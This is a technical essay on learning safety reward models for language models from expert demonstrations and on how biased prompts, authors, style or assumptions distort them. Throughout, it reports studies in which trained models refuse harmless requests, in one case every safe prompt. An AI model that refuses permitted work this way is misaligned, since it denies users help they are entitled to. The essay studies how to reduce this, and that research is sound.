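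Brown and Niekum apply the same idea to whole policies, ranking them by their value-at-risk. They don't use the absolute worst case because it depends on reward functions that fit the demonstrations very badly. Their experiments used grid navigation and simulated driving. For language models, *The Alignment Auditor* cites work by Yang and colleagues on using Bayesian reward models to limit over-optimisation. Ye and Benton cite Coste and colleagues on using ensembles for the same purpose. The penalty would still miss a confidently learned shortcut, because its variance is small.

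The remaining remedy is to collect more data where the current policy could do the most harm. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes choosing queries that lower the learned policy's value-at-risk instead of those that reduce overall uncertainty. A language model developer could calculate the bound for each prompt in a pool and ask an expert to answer the prompt with the highest bound. Trinh and colleagues found in simulations that requesting demonstrations from particular starting points reduced the number needed.

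Ye and Benton had less success with selection. They tried choosing the responses on which the reward model's repeated grades varied most, and those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method improved the reward model's agreement with the expert more than random selection did. The reward model could use only 5 to 10 graded responses at a time, and two prompts written from the same responses often differed more than the selection methods did.

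They also used expert grades to decide when to stop. In the experiments that put examples or rubrics in the prompt, they paused every 50 training steps, collected 100 new expert grades and updated the reward if the expert's average score had clearly dropped. The grades could also help build the next version of the reward. But if a human expert took four minutes per grade, each pause would take almost seven hours, and three pauses would use up a 20-hour budget, leaving no time for demonstrations.

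## What goes wrong when the demonstrations are unrepresentative?

Demonstrations are unrepresentative when their prompts, authors or style differ systematically from the cases the reward model must judge. A wrong formula for how experts choose can similarly produce a bad reward, even from good demonstrations. Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind leaves these biases in place and often makes the reward model more confident in them.

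### Prompts: only harmful requests

A team collecting safety demonstrations naturally starts with dangerous requests, and the expert's answer to most of them is a refusal. In the four-candidate example, suppose every demonstration is a bare refusal, (0,1,0), and the alternative is always a reply with hazardous detail, (1,0,0). "Avoid hazard" and "refuse" both give each demonstration a probability of 0.881, so after $n$ demonstrations the odds between them are

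$$\frac{0.881^n}{0.881^n} = 1.$$

Even ten thousand demonstrations would leave the two candidates tied. The tie is easy to miss because the demonstrations do rule out other candidates. "Support" gives each demonstration a probability of only 0.5, and after ten demonstrations its share of the probability has fallen to about 0.2 per cent. Total uncertainty falls from 2 bits to about 1 bit and then stops falling.

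Plain answers to harmless questions, as in the earlier example about storing medicines, help distinguish "avoid hazard" from "refuse". Two such answers, each compared with a refusal, make "avoid hazard" nearly 18 times as likely as "refuse".

Real models can fit both kinds of data without learning what makes a reply dangerous. A neural network also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to favour refusal whenever the wording resembles the harmful requests in the training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in policies fine-tuned on refusals. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a prompt asking how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a question about retrieving documents legally.

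Before fine-tuning, a version of Llama 3 that had been modified to refuse less rejected 3.6 per cent of these harmless rewrites. After fine-tuning on harmful requests alone, it rejected every harmless rewrite. Adding ordinary instructions and answers to the training data only reduced this to 71.4 per cent. The model still rejected looser paraphrases, which dropped some of the original details, 96.4 per cent of the time when trained without the ordinary instructions and 45.4 per cent of the time when trained with them.

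The team then replaced about 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 harmless ones based on the rewrites. The table shows, in per cent, how this changed the model's behaviour on other tests.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | 22,000 ordinary examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused school mathematics problems | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refused database queries | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Refused harmless prompts that look harmful | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
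| Complied with harmful prompts (SorryBench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched examples clearly helped, though the model still refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked harmful, and it complied with slightly more of the harmful ones. The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which will misclassify some replies. They tested policies, so the results are indirect evidence about reward models, but a reward model fitted to the same data could learn the same association between wording and refusal. Harmless prompts are therefore most useful when they resemble the harmful ones.

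Even a good mixture of prompts isn't enough if the alternative responses are badly chosen. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem with a reward model at OpenAI. Annotators rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7 and also wrote an ideal response, which the team treated as a 7. The training prompts were split equally between requests the model should answer and requests it should firmly refuse, but the policy trained with the resulting reward model refused every safe prompt in the evaluation.

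The team traced this to the low-rated responses, which included a refusal for only a third of the safe prompts. As a result, the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. On safe prompts, the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, so the policy could easily earn reward by refusing. The safety data made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's training data.

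The worked example shows why the missing refusals mattered. If the developer compares a good plain answer with a poorer plain answer, both have the features (0,0,0), so the comparison provides no evidence against "refuse". The developer can get that evidence only if the alternatives include a needless refusal.

The team fixed the data by replacing one of the weaker responses to every safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The retrained policy no longer refused everything, but it was still cautious. In a human evaluation, it answered 84.7 per cent of safe requests, compared with 98.1 per cent for a policy trained only to be helpful. It produced no disallowed content, whereas 6.4 per cent of the helpful-only policy's responses contained some.

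OpenAI later changed what its training rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that refusal training treats each prompt as either safe or unsafe, and so teaches a model when to refuse but not which outputs are dangerous. It proposes rewarding the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. The paper reports better safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and similar safety on openly malicious ones. In the example, this amounts to telling the reward model that "avoid hazard" is right instead of relying on it to infer this from refusals.

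### Authors: one region or one degree of caution

Experts from one country may share assumptions that none of them notices. Mu and colleagues report that in one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. They don't report how many annotators did this or how it affected the trained model. They attribute such problems to gaps in the instructions, which annotators fill with their own habits.

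These annotators were ranking replies, so this is a documented case of author bias in comparisons. There is no reason to expect less bias in demonstrations, since an expert who prefers replies with a US number will probably also write replies with one. A developer therefore can't assume that comparisons will correct the demonstrations if the same kind of people provide both.

The hotline rule is also ambiguous. For users in the United States, "gives a US number" and "gives a number the user can call" describe the same replies, so the two rules remain equally likely no matter how many American conversations are included. A message from someone in Madrid would distinguish them, but only if the person judging the reply knows that the American number is useless there.

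Authors can also differ in how cautious they are. A hospital's lawyer, a crisis counsellor and a pharmacologist may give different but defensible answers to a question about overdoses. If the developer recruits only lawyers, the reward model cannot distinguish a professional habit from a safety requirement.

### Style: tone, length and stock phrases

The reward model may also learn the experts' style instead of their judgement. The length shortcut in the PARED experiments was one example. Mu and colleagues mention a judgmental tone as another, and their rules for a good refusal explicitly penalise it.

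A refusal can itself be a stylistic feature of a demonstration. Safety demonstrations often combine a stock statement, such as "I can't help with that", with an explanation of why the request is dangerous. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal* that the stock statement leads models to rely on superficial cues, so they confuse "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?" Models trained only on the explanations refused fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe.

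In the worked example, take ten supportive refusals, (0,1,1), each paired with hazardous detail. Removing the refusal statement changes each one to (0,0,1). "Avoid hazard" still gives each demonstration a probability of 0.881, but "refuse" now gives it 0.5. Over ten demonstrations, this changes the tie between them to odds of about 288 to 1 against "refuse".

This edit is easy to make, but the result comes from the developer's decision that the refusal statement doesn't matter. If the experts thought a clear refusal was important in itself, for example because a softer reply encourages the user to keep asking, the edited data would not show it.

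### A wrong model of how experts choose

The Boltzmann model treats experts' mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline. A method that assumed the student was choosing well would conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines.

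For one-step answers, it is easy to work out which errors in the model are harmful. Suppose the experts' choices depend on their real reward $r$ and also on a habit $b$, which makes some replies more likely regardless of their quality:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto e^{\alpha r(x,y) + b(x,y)}.$$

The developer doesn't know about the habit and assumes $P(y \mid x) \propto e^{\alpha' \hat r(x,y)}$. With unlimited demonstrations, the fitted probabilities match the experts' exactly. Taking logs of both expressions gives the inferred reward:

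$$\hat r(x,y) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha'}\, r(x,y) + \frac{b(x,y)}{\alpha'} + c(x).$$

A wrong guess about the experts' reliability, $\alpha'$, only rescales the reward, which doesn't change how the reward ranks replies. The constant $c(x)$ is the harmless ambiguity described earlier. But the habit becomes part of the reward, and more data only make the estimate of that wrong reward more precise.

Suppose the experts care only about avoiding hazardous detail, with weights (−2, 0, 0), but also refuse out of habit, which adds 2 to the exponent for every refusal. If $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are both 1, the inferred weights are (−2, 2, 0). A clean refusal then scores 2, while a plain safe answer scores 0, the same as a refusal that leaks hazardous detail. The experts themselves would rate the clean refusal and the safe answer equally, and both above the leaking refusal.

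Under the same formula, many combinations of $r$ and $b$ give the same probabilities, so demonstrations can't reveal the habit. Shah and colleagues restate Armstrong and Mindermann's general proof that, for any reward function, some way of choosing would produce exactly the observed behaviour. Without further assumptions, even infinite data therefore can't identify the reward. For example, an expert who maximises a reward behaves just like one who minimises its negative.

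Shah and colleagues tried to learn the experts' biases from data instead of assuming them. Their experts were simulated agents in a grid with good and bad locations. One "underconfident" agent overestimated the chance of slipping off its path, so it made long detours around dangers it would probably never have met. The team tried to get around the impossibility result in two ways, by giving the learner some tasks where the agent's reward was known and by assuming that the agent was close to optimal.

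Learning the bias could give a better reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the team had to use a neural network to imitate the agent's planning, which introduced errors much larger than the benefit. A language model developer might avoid those errors because one-step answers involve no planning, though nobody appears to have tested this.

A developer could adapt the first approach by including prompts for which independent specialists have agreed that a refusal and a plain answer are equally safe and useful. If an expert chooses the refusal in 88 per cent of these cases, the habit of refusing adds about 2 to the refusal's exponent, and the developer can subtract that amount. But this assumes that the expert is equally cautious on other prompts. Shah and colleagues call a similar assumption in their own work strong, since people may have different biases for different tasks.

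A developer can also be wrong about which replies the expert could have given. If an expert's instructions ruled out a plain answer, a refusal doesn't show whether the expert would have preferred one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about the available choices can be catastrophic.

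Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate model of the expert yields a mostly accurate reward. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far behaviour may depart from three standard models, including the Boltzmann model, before the inferred reward is wrong. They expect no realistic model of human behaviour to be completely right, so a developer needs to know which errors are tolerable. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the reward but that these errors shrink as the model improves. No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for experts writing answers for a language model, so the size of this problem in safety training is unknown.

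### How the bias suppresses the queries that would expose it

The worked example shows how quickly a biased belief can stop the algorithm from asking the questions that would correct it. Suppose only "avoid hazard" and "refuse" remain and are equally likely. The best question again compares a refusal that leaks hazardous detail, (1,1,0), with a plain safe answer, (0,0,0). The two candidates predict opposite answers, so the question is worth 0.47 bits.

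Now add ten demonstrations in which cautious experts refused, (0,1,0), although they could have given a plain safe answer, (0,0,0). "Refuse" gives each of these a probability of 0.881. "Avoid hazard" gives it 0.5, because both replies are free of hazardous detail. The odds for "refuse" become

$$\left(\frac{0.881}{0.5}\right)^{10} \approx 288 \text{ to } 1.$$

The developer is now so sure of the answer that asking about the same pair is worth only about 0.008 bits, and no other pair built from these features is worth more. If a question must be worth at least 0.01 bits to be asked, the developer stops before showing the reviewer any pairs. After nine such demonstrations, asking about the pair would still have been worth 0.013 bits, so the developer would have asked.

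Each time the reviewer preferred the plain answer, the odds would have moved by a factor of about 7.4 towards "avoid hazard". Three such answers would have changed the odds from 288 to 1 for "refuse" to about 1.4 to 1 against it. Because reviewers are inconsistent, reversing the odds would take about four questions on average if "avoid hazard" were true. At four minutes a question, the rule would have saved about a quarter of an hour but left the developer with a reward model that favours refusing everything.

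If the experts' instructions had forbidden plain answers, those ten refusals should have left the odds at 1 to 1. The 288 to 1 odds would then come entirely from wrongly assuming that the experts could have answered plainly.

The value-at-risk check from the previous section would also miss the error. "Avoid hazard" is left with a probability of 0.35 per cent, so a bound at the 95 per cent level excludes it.

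### Recruiting experts who differ

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two experts with the same reward can reveal it up to a constant if they act in sufficiently different environments or value the future differently. These differences change how each expert trades an immediate reward against later ones. In the one-step setting, nothing follows a reply, so this source of information is unavailable.

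They also prove that if part of the situation changes independently of what the experts do, no number of experts can identify the reward, even up to a constant. A user's next prompt is an example when it doesn't depend on the last reply. For one-step answers, however, the reward is ambiguous only by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect how replies to that prompt are ranked.

Having several experts is useful in practice because they may have different habits. Rolland and colleagues assume that every expert behaves optimally, so their theorems don't cover this benefit. In the example, suppose ten experts each choose between a refusal and a plain safe answer to the same kind of question.

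| Experts who refuse | Experts who answer | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 288 to 1 for "refuse" |
| 8 | 2 | 5.3 to 1 for "refuse" |
| 7 | 3 | 1.4 to 1 for "avoid hazard" |
| 6 | 4 | 10 to 1 for "avoid hazard" |

Three plain answers, even if they are in the minority, are enough to change the conclusion, because "refuse" predicts that plain answers will be rare, while "avoid hazard" allows either reply. But adding experts who share the same caution would push the odds further toward "refuse", which is the wrong conclusion. A developer should therefore look for people likely to disagree, such as clinicians from several countries and professions, and record who wrote each answer. Averaging the answers can hide the disagreement that makes them useful.

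The feasible-set method of Kim and colleagues gives a minority more influence, because each expert contributes a separate constraint. Ten cautious refusals constrain the set no more than one does. A refusal is among the best replies under both "avoid hazard" and "refuse", so both stay in the set and the method never produces the odds of 288 to 1. Under "refuse", a plain answer scores 2 points less than a refusal. A single expert who gives a plain answer can therefore rule out "refuse", unless the developer has allowed that expert an error of at least 2 points.

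Kim and colleagues prove that, on some data, maximum-entropy methods and methods that learn from rankings stay wrong by a fixed amount, while the feasible-set method recovers the right rewards as closely as desired. In their calculator experiment, the feasible-set method's accuracy rose from 64 per cent with one demonstrator to 75 per cent with all five. The method's weakness is that it gives a careless expert as much power to exclude a reward as a perceptive one.

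### Showing what to avoid

A negative demonstration is a reply that an expert marks as one the model should not give. Ordinary demonstrations don't mark any reply as bad, so what they rule out depends on which alternatives they are compared with. How much a negative demonstration helps depends on the kind of bad reply. The table shows how far one negative demonstration shifts the odds towards "avoid hazard" and away from "refuse" when the better reply is a plain safe answer.

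| Reply marked as bad | Odds for "avoid hazard" over "refuse" |
|---|---|
| Hazardous detail (1,0,0) | 1.8 to 1 |
| Needless refusal (0,1,0) | 4.2 to 1 |
| Refusal that leaks hazardous detail (1,1,0) | 7.4 to 1 |

The most useful of the three examples combines the feature the developer wants to penalise with the feature the demonstrations may have wrongly rewarded. The least useful is the obvious one, a reply that gives dangerous instructions.

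Mu and colleagues generated bad replies on purpose. For a request that the model should refuse, a language model wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with the forbidden content. They used these sets to fit a linear reward on about 20 features, such as whether a reply apologises, refuses or judges the user. Another language model estimated the features, using instructions they had tuned on 518 hand-labelled replies. During training, they added this reward to the one from a reward model trained only for helpfulness.

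The resulting policy answered 97.0 per cent of safe requests and avoided disallowed content in 97.3 per cent of responses. It refused far less than the policy trained on human safety data but was slightly less safe. Adding the rules to an overcautious human-data reward model also reduced over-refusal, by 16 percentage points in a smaller policy. These results don't isolate the value of negative examples, because the rules also defined exactly what the reward measured. The method needs experts who can state their standard as rules, and doing so is often hardest on tasks where demonstrations are most useful.

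Experiments on inferring the standard from negative demonstrations have used much simpler tasks. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) starts with a few trajectories that clearly violate safety limits and a large mixed set in which some trajectories are safer than others. It trains a cost model with the Bradley–Terry formula to give the violations a higher cost than the mixed set. It then trains a policy to imitate the mixed set while avoiding actions with a high predicted cost. In simulated control and navigation tasks, the paper reports a nearly 2.8-fold improvement in safety over the best earlier method without a loss of performance.

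The mixed set doesn't have to be safe, which would suit a developer with a few expert-marked failures and many ordinary replies. With text, however, the cost model could learn to recognise who wrote a reply, like the classifiers described earlier.

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, used positive and negative demonstrations to learn which squares to avoid in a five-by-five grid described in text. DistilBERT, a small language model, never entered a danger zone in ten trials after they fine-tuned it with the learned constraint, but it reached the goal safely only 20 per cent of the time. A version with a hand-written constraint had very few violations and reached the goal safely 90 per cent of the time. An agent can avoid every danger zone by doing almost nothing, so a count of violations is of little use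 unless the developer also measures success. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to report over-refusal alongside harmful replies.

### Penalising what no expert has shown

A coverage penalty lowers the score of behaviour that doesn't appear in any demonstration. Kim and colleagues propose one to stop a learned reward from treating unobserved actions as optimal. For one-step answers, it would require every reply unlike the experts' to score below the best reply by some margin. This protects against new kinds of dangerous reply that would otherwise get a high score.

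But if all the experts refused, the coverage penalty also applies to a plain safe answer, because no expert demonstrated one. Suppose the developer has learned the right reward, "avoid hazard", under which a refusal and a plain answer both score zero. A coverage penalty of 0.5 lowers the plain answer's score to −0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that started out equally likely to give either reply would become about 148 times as likely to refuse as to answer. The penalty would cause over-refusal even though the learned reward was correct.

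If the demonstrations include plain answers to harmless questions, the penalty falls on needless refusals instead. The penalty therefore makes sense only after the developer has chosen the prompts. The developer also has to define what counts as similar to a demonstration, since a language model's replies almost never match an expert's word for word.

### Trusting the demonstrations less

A developer who suspects bias can lower $\alpha$, the confidence in the experts, so that each demonstration moves the belief less. Halving $\alpha$ to 0.5 reduces the odds after ten cautious refusals from 288 to 1 to about 45 to 1. Asking about the pair that separates the two candidates is then worth 0.046 bits, so the developer would ask if the threshold were 0.01.

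Lower confidence only delays the problem. At $\alpha = 0.5$, fifteen cautious refusals produce about the same certainty as ten did before. Lower confidence also weakens what the model correctly learns from the demonstrations. After the three supportive refusals in the original example, the probability of "give detail" would be 1.6 per cent instead of 0.08 per cent. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the value Bıyık and colleagues used in most of their simulations, it would still be 23 per cent, barely below its initial 25 per cent. Such a low value makes sense only if many comparisons will follow.

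The feasible-set method has the same trade-off. Kim and colleagues assume that the error allowed for each expert is large enough to keep the true reward in the set. Suppose the true reward penalizes needless refusals, with weights (−2, −2, 0). A cautious refusal then falls 2 points short of a plain answer, so the developer must allow an error of at least 2. But a refusal also falls exactly 2 points short under "give detail", so the same allowance readmits that candidate, which rewards hazardous detail.

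### Reserving some questions for random pairs

Reserving some questions for random pairs, as suggested earlier, ensures that some useful questions still get asked when the posterior is biased. In the example, suppose "avoid hazard" is true and the odds are 288 to 1 against it. If all eight combinations of features are equally common, bringing the odds to even would take about 13 random pairs on average, or about four questions on the best pair. If a fifth of the questions were reserved for random pairs, this would take about 65 questions in total.

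This is feasible, but the assumption about the features is optimistic. The two candidates predict opposite preferences on only 4 of the 28 possible pairs, and each of these includes a refusal that reveals hazardous detail, which a real model may rarely produce. Choosing pairs to test a suspected bias would take fewer questions, but random pairs can reveal a bias that nobody suspected.

The stopping rule must not apply to the reserved questions, or it would cancel them for the same reason it cancelled the others. At least some of them should go to qualified people who wrote none of the demonstrations and don't share the demonstrators' background. If the demonstrators refused because of their instructions, asking them to compare replies without those instructions could reveal that. But if they actually prefer a refusal, or a reply with a US hotline number, their comparisons will repeat the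 bias.
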